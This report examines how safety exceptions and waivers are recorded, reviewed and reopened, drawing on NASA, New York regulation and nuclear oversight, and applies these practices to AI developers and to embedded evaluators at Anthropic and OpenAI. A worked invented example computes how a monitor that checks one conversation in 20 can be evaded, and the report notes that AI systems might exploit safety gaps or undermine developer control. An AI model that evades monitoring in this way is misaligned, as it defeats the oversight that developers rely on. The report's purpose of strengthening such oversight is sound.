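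Only the federal rules and the EU registration duty are designed to make individual decisions public, and both depend on officials or companies to classify their own systems honestly. For AI developers, the public duties mainly expose rule changes. If a company relaxes a test for all its future models, Californians should be able to read its reasons within 30 days, but they may never find out if it skips the same test once for one model.

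## How can exceptions be recorded and brought back before a deployment decision?

A developer can make sure that the people deciding on its next release learn of a skipped test, even if the public never does. It needs a list of its exceptions, an end date for each one and a rule that the list must be presented at the release meeting.

NASA and New York's financial regulator already use some of these parts. "In use" in the table means that an organisation has adopted the part, not that anyone has measured whether it prevents accidents. Apparently nobody has compared organisations that have such rules with similar ones that don't.

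| Part | Failure it is meant to prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One register | Two offices keep conflicting records | In use at NASA |
| A full record of each exception | The next reader sees the approval but not what it assumed | In use at NASA |
| Lapse by default | An exception runs on because nobody looks at it | In use for NASA's interim rules and, in part, in New York |
| Renewal by a different person | The first approver signs again out of habit | Mostly judgement; NASA does something similar for urgent waivers |
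| Closure only on proof of correction | Staff close an entry because the paperwork is complete | Judgement, based on cases such as the O-rings |
| A full list before each deployment decision | Managers never hear about exceptions that a board has already approved | Judgement; NASA's assessment team wanted a similar review before each shuttle flight |

### One register

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had two records of the same booster joint, and only one of them listed a backup seal. With a single register, staff have only one entry to keep correct.

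Under NASA Ames Research Center's *Deviation and Waiver (D/W) Process* (2023), waiver requests get tracking numbers in the same system as problem reports, so an engineer investigating a faulty valve should be able to find the waiver for its missing test there. But staff have to apply for access, so a manager without an account can't look anything up.

Ames keeps refused requests too, and an approver who refuses one must give written reasons. Without those records, a team could take a rejected request to another approver who had never heard of it. The system's manager also reviews the archive for patterns. If many projects ask for relief from the same rule, the rule may be wrong.

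A local register doesn't help people at other sites, so NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) has each centre send headquarters a copy of every decided request within ten days. An older NASA directive made this standard mandatory. But the current directive on relief, which expires on 21 December 2026, lists no other documents as applicable, so projects may now be free to treat the standard as guidance.

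NASA has also displayed a waiver on the rule itself. The front page of its general safety requirements (NASA, 2017) listed a waiver of paragraph 3.11 above the table of contents, so anyone who opened the document could see that part of it did not apply everywhere. Such a notice takes little effort to add and is hard to miss, but it would not work for a rule with hundreds of waivers.

*Position*, a paper written for the ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes an "AI safety debt register" made up of structured "debt cards". "Debt" here means the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. The idea also appeared at a workshop of CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference.

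A debt register covers more than a register of exceptions would. It could have included OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy, for example, although no requirement called for one. But people must agree on what a system "needs", which is much harder than checking whether it meets a written rule.

The paper also warns that attackers, and AI systems themselves, may exploit such gaps. Because a complete register would help them do this, a company has good reason to restrict who can read it, as long as everyone who makes the deployment decision can.

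### What each entry should contain

NASA's 2010 form usefully requires the requester to copy out the exact text of the requirement and then write the text that will replace it. The replacement binds the project and should specify what evidence will show compliance. In the invented valve case, "500 openings" would become "300 openings, plus a signed leak check on the day of launch", which a later reader could check.

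On the form, the requester also provides background for managers who review the request but may not know the system. NASA asks for a specific duration, such as "until launch" or a month and year. Ames asks for the condition that will end the waiver and any conflict the waiver might create with other requirements.

The safety official signs to confirm that the request is within policy, that the right experts have reviewed it and that it records their concerns. The official does not accept the risk by signing. A manager senior to the requester must do that separately, so that a later reader can tell who checked the request and who accepted the risk.

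The entry also needs an owner to make sure the conditions are met and the gap is closed. It should name the owner's post as well as the person, so that the job passes to the next holder when that person leaves.

Finally, the entry should list the events that force a review before the end date. In its software guidance, NASA tells approvers to consider later missions as well as the present one, because software often gets reused or takes on a more critical role. New York's rules require companies to update their risk assessments every year and whenever a change in business or technology materially changes the risk. Somebody has to judge whether a change is material, and that person may be busy or keen to launch. A named event, such as "the model gets access to a web browser", leaves less room for argument. But nobody can list every event in advance, so the register also needs a general trigger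 for material changes in risk.

### What happens when time runs out?

New York's cybersecurity regulation covers banks, insurers and other companies supervised by the state's Department of Financial Services. It lets a company's chief information security officer approve compensating measures in place of some standard protections. The text in Gibson Dunn's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) handles the passage of time in three ways:

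- **Common passwords:** A large company that cannot block them on some accounts needs its security chief to approve both the reason and the substitute in writing at least once a year. Without a new signature, the permission runs out.
- **Multi-factor authentication:** This means asking users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The security chief can approve a substitute in writing and must see that it is reviewed at least annually. On a plain reading, missing the review breaks the rule but does not end the approval.
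- **Intrusion monitoring:** A large company can replace the required tools with an approved substitute, and this section sets no date for looking at it again. The annual risk assessment should still cover whether the company's protections work.

The password rule is the best model, because inaction ends the exception. Under the other two, inaction lets it continue.

A yearly review is also more useful if it covers the reason for the exception as well as the substitute safeguard. Companies that cannot encrypt stored data must review each year whether encryption has become feasible. New York once allowed a similar exception for data sent over outside networks but removed it in the 2023 amendment.

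Rule changes can also create many exceptions at once. According to Insure Reinsure (2026), companies needed multi-factor authentication only for remote access before November 2025 but now need it for all access to all their systems, which is likely to cause difficulties with shop terminals and similar equipment. If a company approves all its substitutes for multi-factor authentication in the same week, it will have to review them all in the same week a year later. Staggered end dates would spread out the reviews.

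NASA's temporary directives expire by default after 12 months, or earlier if a permanent version replaces them, and NASA removes expired ones from its online library. An office that wants more time can submit a replacement, revise the directive or apply for a waiver of the deadline. NASA's form for one such application, about storing hazardous chemicals, has spaces for a new date and for signatures from the requesting and approving offices. An office can therefore extend a directive only if it asks and another office agrees.

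When an exception for a system already in use expires, switching the system off may hurt the people who depend on it. The record should include a fallback, such as returning customers to an older version or removing one feature. Otherwise managers will have to choose between a damaging shutdown and a quick renewal, and they will usually renew.

### Who renews it, and who can close it?

The person who approved an exception is poorly placed to review it, because refusing to renew it can look like admitting a mistake. New York's regulation allows the same security chief to approve a substitute and review it.

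When work at NASA cannot wait for the usual approval, the senior safety official and the senior manager on site can sign a waiver for the immediate operation and a specific period. They must send it to the centre's safety office within three business days. The officials who would normally have handled the request then decide whether the waiver must go through the full process.

Having a different person approve a renewal does not guarantee an independent judgment. A deputy may not want to contradict her boss, and if Vaughan is right about NASA, a colleague from the same group may find the same damage equally normal. The second approver should therefore ask for evidence that did not exist the first time. If there is none and the justification is word for word the same, the approver has reason to doubt the renewal. A new approver also needs longer to understand the case, which is another reason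 to keep a full record.

Organisations need a stricter rule for closing an exception than most tracking systems apply. In NASA's 2010 standard, the 19-step procedure for handling a request ends once everyone has filed the documents, and no step involves going back to check that the safeguards are in place. The standard separately requires the requester and the manager who accepted the risk to make sure that they are, and plans to reduce the risk must include dates or milestones.

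A better rule would let staff mark an exception as corrected only if they attach the proof, such as the report on the last 200 valve openings, and the office responsible for the requirement agrees. Exceptions closed for other reasons need their own labels, such as "requirement changed", "equipment retired" or "reclassified". Under this rule, the staff at Marshall could not have closed the O-ring problem based on a contractor's letter.

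### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI company's safety framework requires a test of whether a model can help people break into computer systems. The model may solve at most ten of the test's 50 problems. The testers must use the exact version that customers will get, but the company kept training the model after the test and did not want to delay the release.

| Field | Entry |
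|---|---|
| Requirement | Run all 50 problems on the version to be released |
| Gap | Testers used build 12. The company is releasing build 15, which has had three more weeks of training |
| Reason | Repeating the test would take two weeks |
| Evidence | Build 12 solved 4 of 50 problems. Build 15 solved 1 of 10 in a short retest |
| Conditions | The model gets no tools and can only write text. Testers finish the full test on build 15 by 31 May |
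| Claim weakened | "The model gives attackers little help" |
| Owner | Head of testing |
| Approver | Head of the safety office, who does not report to the product team |
| Approved and ends | 1 March to 31 May |
| Events that force a review | New tools, further training or a serious case of misuse |
| If it lapses | Customers go back to the previous model |

The short retest had too few problems to show that the model's success rate is within the permitted 20 per cent. The model solved one problem in ten. If those ten were a fair sample, a model with a true success rate of 39 per cent, almost twice the limit, would still solve no more than one of them about one time in 20. The approver was therefore reasonable to insist on the full test, but anyone who sees only "retest passed" will not understand why she did.

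On 20 April, the product team proposes an update for 12 May that uses build 19 and gives the model a terminal, where it can run code. The waiver has not expired, but new tools and further training are both on the list of events that reopen it, so the exception has to go back for a decision before the update. Without the list, the team could argue that the waiver still covers the model.

The terminal matters more than the extra training because it lets the model run its attack code, read the error and try again. A model that can only write text gets no feedback when its code fails, so the text-only results are a poor guide to what it could do with a terminal.

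### Linking the exception to a safety case

The record includes which claim the exception weakens, and this connects the register to a safety case, the structured argument that the Ministry of Defence required for the Nimrod. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added safety cases to their safety frameworks.

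A safety case has a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom, with arguments explaining why each level supports the one above. In the invented example, the main claim is that releasing the model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks. The two supporting claims are that the model gives attackers little help and that the company would catch people who tried to misuse it. The evidence for the first is the 50-problem test, and the evidence for the second is a monitor that checks customers' conversations.

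Staff can link an exception to the argument in three steps:

1. They mark the affected evidence as incomplete, here the test on build 12.
2. They follow the argument upwards and mark every claim that relies on that evidence.
3. For each marked claim, they find other evidence, narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, or ask someone with authority to accept the doubt.

In March, the company could have narrowed its claim to "build 15 gives attackers little help when it has no tools". The plan to give it a terminal would then clearly have fallen outside the safety case, even if everyone had forgotten the waiver.

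Linking each exception to the safety-case claim it weakens also helps reviewers find dangerous combinations. Sixty exceptions form 1,770 pairs, too many to examine one by one, so a reviewer can start with the pairs that weaken the same claim.

The invented company has such a pair. On 15 March, it approved a second exception, which lets the monitor check one conversation in 20, instead of all of them, while engineers repair it. If the monitor picks conversations at random, an attacker who needs ten conversations has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them will be checked. The approver accepted this because the cyber test had suggested that the model was not much use to attackers. But the company had run that test on an old build, so the second exception relied on evidence that the first had put in doubt.

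The link works only if the safety case is sound. Feakins and colleagues argue that many safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of deployment and rely on tests in which the developer found no problems. An exception to a test then weakens the main support for the argument, whereas an aircraft's safety case would also draw on how engineers had designed the aircraft. They also found a published example that offers evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. A reviewer could not tell from such a case which assumption an exception breaks.

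Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. But they also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms what everyone has already decided. The Nimrod's safety case is a good example. A register could help a little by listing exceptions that a confident safety case leaves out. That is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested a register and a safety case together on an AI system.

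### What the release meeting sees

A poor summary for the meeting in May would read "Cyber test: passed, waiver approved". The full list should be available to everyone in the room, with the exceptions that have changed since the last meeting at the top:

| Exception | What the approver assumed | What has changed | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test run on an old build | Build 15, with no tools | The update uses build 19 and adds a terminal | Test build 19 with the terminal, release without the terminal, or grant a new exception |
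| Monitor checks one conversation in 20 | The model is little use to attackers | The evidence for this is out of date, and a terminal could make the model more useful | Repair the monitor first, check more conversations, or grant a new exception |

Releasing build 19 without the terminal would still require a new test or a new exception, because of the extra training. The people at the meeting may also decide to release everything, in which case they would be accepting both risks openly, and somebody would have to put their name to a new set of reasons.

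The list should also include requirements that somebody has ruled irrelevant. NASA's 2010 form makes this easy because it includes "non-applicable" as a type of request and requires the requester to supply a documented, peer-reviewed analysis. If OpenAI had used such a form for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's interpretation of the misalignment rule would have had its own entry, and people at each later release meeting could have checked whether that interpretation still held.

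### How long will the list get?

The average number of open exceptions equals the number of new ones each month multiplied by their average duration in months. This is Little's law, a standard result about queues, and it holds as long as both figures are stable. A company that grants six exceptions a month, each lasting ten months, will have 60 open on average. If each lasts three months, it will have 18. A release meeting that spends five minutes on each exception would need five hours to review 60 and an hour and a half to review 18.

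It is tempting to conclude that the company should set a three-month limit. But a limit shortens the list only if people correct the problems faster. If repairs still take ten months, each exception needs its original approval and three renewals:

| | Open exceptions | Decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions last ten months, with one approval each | 60 | 6 |
| Exceptions last three months, with one approval each | 18 | 6 |
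| Approvals last three months, but repairs take ten | 60 | 24 |

In the last case, the reviewers have four times as much work and the list is no shorter. The extra decisions may still be worthwhile for the most dangerous exceptions, because someone looks at them every three months. With trivial ones, people mostly learn to sign quickly. It makes sense for serious exceptions to expire sooner than minor ones.

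Even when exceptions are being corrected faster, the number open can take months to fall. Suppose the company starts with 60 open exceptions and corrects every new one within three months, while the old ones stay open for their full ten months. Each month, six old exceptions end and six new ones begin, so the total stays at 60 for the first three months. It then falls by six a month, reaching 18 by the end of the tenth month. A manager who checked the total after three months would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

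Averages can also hide neglected exceptions. If five of the six new exceptions each month last one month and the other lasts 55 months, the average life is still ten months and the total still settles at 60. But 55 of the 60 will be long-lived ones, some more than four years old.

### Four measures worth watching

A total is easy to misread, as the shuttle's waiver counts showed. NASA's 2010 form adds another complication, because each request can cover only one requirements document. A single gap that breaks rules in three documents therefore needs three requests. Four other measures give a better picture:

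- **Age.** Count from the first approval, and do not let a renewal or a new tracking number reset the clock. The oldest exceptions deserve attention as well as the median. Looking only at the average life of closed exceptions would leave out those that nobody ever closes.
- **Share past expiry.** If exceptions really lapse by default, no system should be relying on one that has expired. If nine of 60 exceptions are past their end dates and the systems are still running, the dates mean little.
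- **Repeated renewals.** One renewal may mean that a repair took longer than planned. Several renewals with the same justification suggest that nobody is working on the repair, or that the requirement is wrong and its owner should change it.
- **Reclassifications.** Suppose that 18 exceptions leave the register in a quarter. If engineers corrected 15 of them, the product has improved. If they corrected three and managers reclassified 15, most of the gaps are still there.

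No research has established what level of any of these measures should cause concern. An organisation would have to start with its own figures and look into sudden changes. It should also avoid rewarding managers for a low total, since Marshall's push to clear old problems came shortly before the O-ring problem was closed by mistake.

### How people will get round it

The easiest way to defeat an expiry rule is to renew every exception automatically. With software, a manager can extend 40 entries in one click. A company could require a separate reason for each renewal and send the third renewal of any exception to a more senior person. People can still copy and paste reasons, but the repetition will be visible in the record.

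To find unrecorded exceptions, a reviewer has to start from the requirements instead of the register. A release team could fill in a compliance matrix like NASA's for every model, including the reasoning and the location of the documents. Any requirement with neither a test result nor an exception is a gap that somebody forgot or chose not to mention. The matrix does not catch wrong "yes" answers, so someone outside the team should check a sample against the evidence.

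A slow procedure also encourages people to avoid registering exceptions. Negotiating relief from an outside body's requirement can take NASA several months. A team that expects such a delay has a strong reason to decide that it needs no exception. NASA's arrangement for urgent waivers is a sensible answer, because people can record the exception at once and make the full case later.

Penalties for missing records can also help. According to National Law Review (2023), New York's regulator found after an incident that an insurance agency had broken the cybersecurity rules. The agency had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, and its security chief had not approved an equivalent control in writing. Written approval would have helped only if that control was good enough, but without the approval the agency could not argue that it was.

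Overloaded reviewers will approve things they have not read. NASA tries to limit the load by sending headquarters only certain kinds of request, such as those on subjects that have caused serious accidents before. A release meeting can discuss only the exceptions that are serious or have changed. But whoever sorts the list has a lot of influence over what attendees notice, so the sorter should not come from the team that wants to launch, and attendees should be able to ask about any other entry.

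The hardest problem may be fear of keeping a record, because a court or regulator could read a register of exceptions as a list of admissions. New York has reduced this fear in two ways. An approved substitute counts as following the rule, so recording one does not admit a violation. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* describes the second change, a new option in the annual filing for companies that did break a rule. Previously, a company that found any violation could not certify its compliance for that year, however minor or quickly corrected the violation was. Now it can file an acknowledgement that lists each section it did not materially comply with, describes the shortfall and gives a timetable for fixing it. The top executive and the security chief must both sign. The company is still admitting a violation, so its lawyers may remain nervous, but it no longer has to choose between filing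 a false certificate and filing nothing.

AI developers could borrow the idea of a permitted exception. California's law requires them to follow their published frameworks. If a framework allowed exceptions with a written record, an independent approver and an end date, a developer that used the procedure properly would arguably still be following its framework, though no court has tested that argument. A loosely worded clause would let a company excuse almost anything, so the conditions would have to be at least as strict as New York's, under which a substitute must be "reasonably equivalent or more secure".

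## Who can reopen a waiver after it has been granted?

A register can bring an exception to a meeting's attention, but somebody there must also be able to change it. Anyone who wants to reopen a waiver needs four things:

1. Knowledge that the exception exists, and of what its approver assumed.
2. Standing to object, so that the decision-makers have to treat the objection as part of their business.
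3. Someone with a duty to answer, giving reasons that the objector can check.
4. Power to hold the deployment until the answer arrives.

People can easily forget to hold the launch while a reopened waiver is under review. A launch can't be undone, so even an excellent answer comes too late if the rocket has already left.

No single person needs all four. A technician who knows that the launch crew has shortened a leak check can tell an engineer with standing to object, and the engineer can ask the launch director to wait. But the objection can get lost each time it is passed on.

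### The person who signed

The person who approved a waiver often has what she needs to reopen it. She knows what she assumed, and she can usually withdraw her approval before the deployment. Federal agencies' chief AI officers, for example, may revoke a waiver at any time.

Lawrence Mulloy could have held up six shuttle flights by refusing to waive his own launch constraint on the O-rings, but he believed the case for flying. An approver's power to reopen a waiver is therefore most useful when she receives facts that she accepts as new. It does little to correct a mistake in her own reasoning, which someone else has to find.

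### A technical authority

Before the Columbia accident, NASA employed safety officials to find such mistakes, but they depended on the shuttle programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme bought its safety services from NASA's centres and so paid the experts who were supposed to oversee it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. In meetings, safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information.

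The board compared this arrangement with two US Navy programmes. The Navy set up one of them, SUBSAFE, two months after the USS Thresher sank in 1963, to stop submarines from flooding. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the office that owns the requirement and the office that verifies compliance. The board noted that the Navy granted few waivers. The Navy also restricted the depth and manoeuvres of existing submarines until it had independently recertified them.

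Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, gives safety decisions to the engineers who own the technical requirements. Its director serves for at least eight years. The programme records the reason for every requirement, so someone who questions an old waiver can find out what the rule was for. The programme's leaders also tell managers to do the critical examination themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion.

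By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, which puts the accident rate at no more than about one in 1,800 reactor-years, at 95 per cent confidence. But that record reflects the whole programme, including its training and its relative protection from budget cuts, so we can't tell from it how much the waiver rules contributed. The board also chose its examples because they had done well, which is the reverse of the selection problem in accident inquiries. Other organisations may have had a technical authority and still suffered disasters.

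The same caution applies to the board's third example, the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks whether US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for those rockets and 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. It credited the company's checks with significantly reducing engineering errors, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

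The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with sole power to waive technical requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. An earlier task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" needed to certify a flight, so that it could stop any launch. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent office should be able to shut down flight preparations.

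NASA at first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who appointed engineers to exercise it in particular technical fields. In 2006 it moved most of the work to engineering, safety and medical authorities at its centres. NASA's Administrator can still overrule them.

In June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go". They worried that foam might break off small ramps on the external tank and wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station until a rescue. The two officials did not appeal, because they accepted that the plan protected the crew.

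Discovery flew safely that July, although one safe flight cannot settle who was right. The two men understood the issue, had the standing to object and got an answer from the head of the agency, but they could not hold the launch against his wishes. They still did much better than the engineers who objected to Challenger's launch, because the person making the decision heard the two men's objection directly and had to take personal responsibility for the risk.

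### Formal dissent

Objecting is part of a technical authority's job, but an ordinary engineer needs a procedure for it. NASA's Formal Dissent gives the engineer a formal right to object and a recorded reply, but no power to stop the work. A new procedure also does not remove the fear of annoying a manager. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had found that it was hard to get dissenting opinions up NASA's hierarchy, even though the agency had an anonymous reporting system.

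The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets an employee file a "differing professional opinion" about an established decision. A panel of people who were not involved in the decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. Geologists had found another fault near the plant, and Peck argued that the reactors should not run until the owner had shown that they met the earthquake conditions in their licence. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014 and then his appeal, and the reactors ran throughout. The agency concluded that an earthquake on the fault would not shake the plant harder than one the owner had already analysed.

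Peck may have been wrong, and a good procedure would not always agree with the dissenter. But he waited about a year for an answer while the practice he objected to continued. An answer that late can still matter for a reactor with decades left to run, but an AI developer may have released another model by then.

The number of dissents is hard to interpret. If an organisation receives none in a year, its staff may agree with its decisions or may have given up on the procedure. It would be more useful to know how long the organisation took to answer dissents and how often a dissent changed the decision.

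### A company board

Directors can overrule anyone who works for the company, but they usually know least about a particular test. OpenAI's directors, for example, heard about the GPT-4 launch in India too late to stop it. When they later dismissed Sam Altman, he returned within a week. Dismissing a chief executive is also far too drastic a response to one skipped review.

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee a board oversight body with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if the model would otherwise qualify.

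On paper, this is the most complete power to reopen an exception at any company discussed here. Outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. The members also need to learn about exceptions from someone other than the managers who granted them. Mira Murati could check a claimed legal clearance herself, but a part-time director may never hear of such a claim.

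### Courts and petitions

People outside the organisation have less information and usually have to act in public. Richard Brodsky, a member of New York's state assembly, spent years trying to reopen an exemption at the Indian Point nuclear plant north of New York City. Fire rules required a barrier that would protect certain electrical cables for one hour, but tests showed that the plant's material could fail sooner. In 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempted one reactor and accepted 30 minutes in one area and 24 in another. It relied on other protections, such as the small amount of burnable material nearby.

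In *Brodsky v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could grant such exemptions and did not have to hold a hearing. But the agency had not explained why it gave the public no chance to comment on its finding that the exemption would not significantly affect the environment, so the court sent that question back to the agency. The NRC then invited comments and kept the exemption, and the courts upheld the result.

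Brodsky got an answer after more than five years, but he never got the exemption suspended. The judges reviewed how the NRC had reached its decision, not whether 24 minutes was long enough. That limit is sensible because judges lack expertise in fire engineering, but it means that a court can order an agency to reconsider an exception without changing the exception itself.

Brodsky could at least find the exemption, because the NRC had published it. But in *Nuclear Safety*, a 2008 report on fire protection, GAO found that the NRC had no central database of exemptions or of long-running compensating measures. Some plants had relied on such measures, mainly staff who patrolled for fires, instead of making repairs. A database would have helped inspectors check individual plants and shown the agency where compliance was getting worse.

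Anyone can also petition the NRC to change, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed over four years. Some petitions may have had no merit, and a plant may have fixed a problem before an order was necessary. Still, petitioners could reasonably conclude that, although they had a right to an answer, they had little chance of a different decision.

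### The 737 MAX 7 request

Objectors have a better chance before an exemption takes effect. In late 2023, Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, a smaller MAX model that the agency had not yet approved. If pilots left the engines' anti-ice system on for more than about five minutes in dry air, part of the engine housing could overheat and break up. Boeing wanted to deliver the aircraft while it designed a repair. Until 2026, pilots would have had to remember to switch the system off.

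The request went into a public docket, an online file where anyone can read and comment on applications. A pilots' union and a safety group objected. Interest in the request grew quickly after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024. Senator Tammy Duckworth urged the FAA to refuse it. Boeing withdrew the request on 29 January and said it would complete the repair as part of the approval process.

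This comes close to meeting all four conditions. The objectors knew about the hazard and had standing to comment, the FAA had to decide the application, and Boeing could not deliver the MAX 7 in the meantime. But the panel accident had nothing to do with the anti-ice system, and without it Boeing might well have got its exemption. The docket also did not affect the MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft already in service, which had the same fault and kept flying under the five-minute instruction. An objector can stop a new exception more easily than end an old one, because airlines and passengers already depend on the aircraft the old one covers.

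### Whistleblowers

AI companies have no public docket for exceptions, so outsiders may depend on an employee who speaks up. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Developers must follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reasonably believes the company skipped a required test should be protected.

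Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and normally pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly update comes close to a duty to answer, and a board could learn from the quarterly reports about exceptions that managers had not mentioned. But a company that releases models every few weeks could release several before its directors see a report, and a report does not delay a release.

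The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test may not be covered. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group from retaliation, including contractors, but it would not give them power to hold a release either.

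### METR at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work within their companies. Before then, outsiders mainly tested the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the change could matter for exceptions because a test of the finished model cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to a warning.

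Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company gave a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

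METR's first big assessment under high access, which examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, suggests what such a team can do. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but still found it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public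 statement was accurate, but it didn't tell readers how close the figure was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reader thus questioned a company's judgement that its own model fell below a threshold, and a judgement of that kind can make a waiver unnecessary. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, and had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

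Readers also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the categories in its October announcement. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied. The next few reports should show whether the narrower October rule makes a difference.

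Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected a similar comparison when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first proposed the arrangement. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first objection is right, and it rules METR out as a source of holds. The social ties are a fair reason for caution, although METR did publish a disagreement with Anthropic on a sensitive subject.

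### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, but the programme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It began on 16 November 2026, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each working on particular questions.

The new terms are still an improvement. As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

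Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. That is a different question from whether managers skipped a test. If employees tell them about an exception, they may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This rule makes sense for rumours but works less well for exceptions that nobody wrote down, because conversation may be the only evidence of them.

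Assessors may also find it hard to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If staff without prior approval contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

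Transluce's six-week pilot covers OpenAI's alignment tests, and its staff may read safety case documents. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. If Transluce found that a test had not met its stated conditions, people with the power to halt a release would hear about it from someone outside management. The work was due to start only in early December, so nobody yet knows whether they would act.

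The accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September adds another kind of outsider, the external auditor. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

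| Outsider | Can it see exceptions? | Can it publish them? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably many, given its broad access | Yes, after Anthropic's removals | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Those that bear on its questions about control | Yes, but it needs confirmation of what staff say | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Those that affect one large training run, with a study of monitors planned | Yes, subject to removals and delays | No |
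| Transluce at OpenAI | Those in the alignment tests and safety documents it receives | Yes, except for internal-only models | No, but it can go to a committee that can |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Few, since it mainly studies how models work inside | It will publish some findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No |
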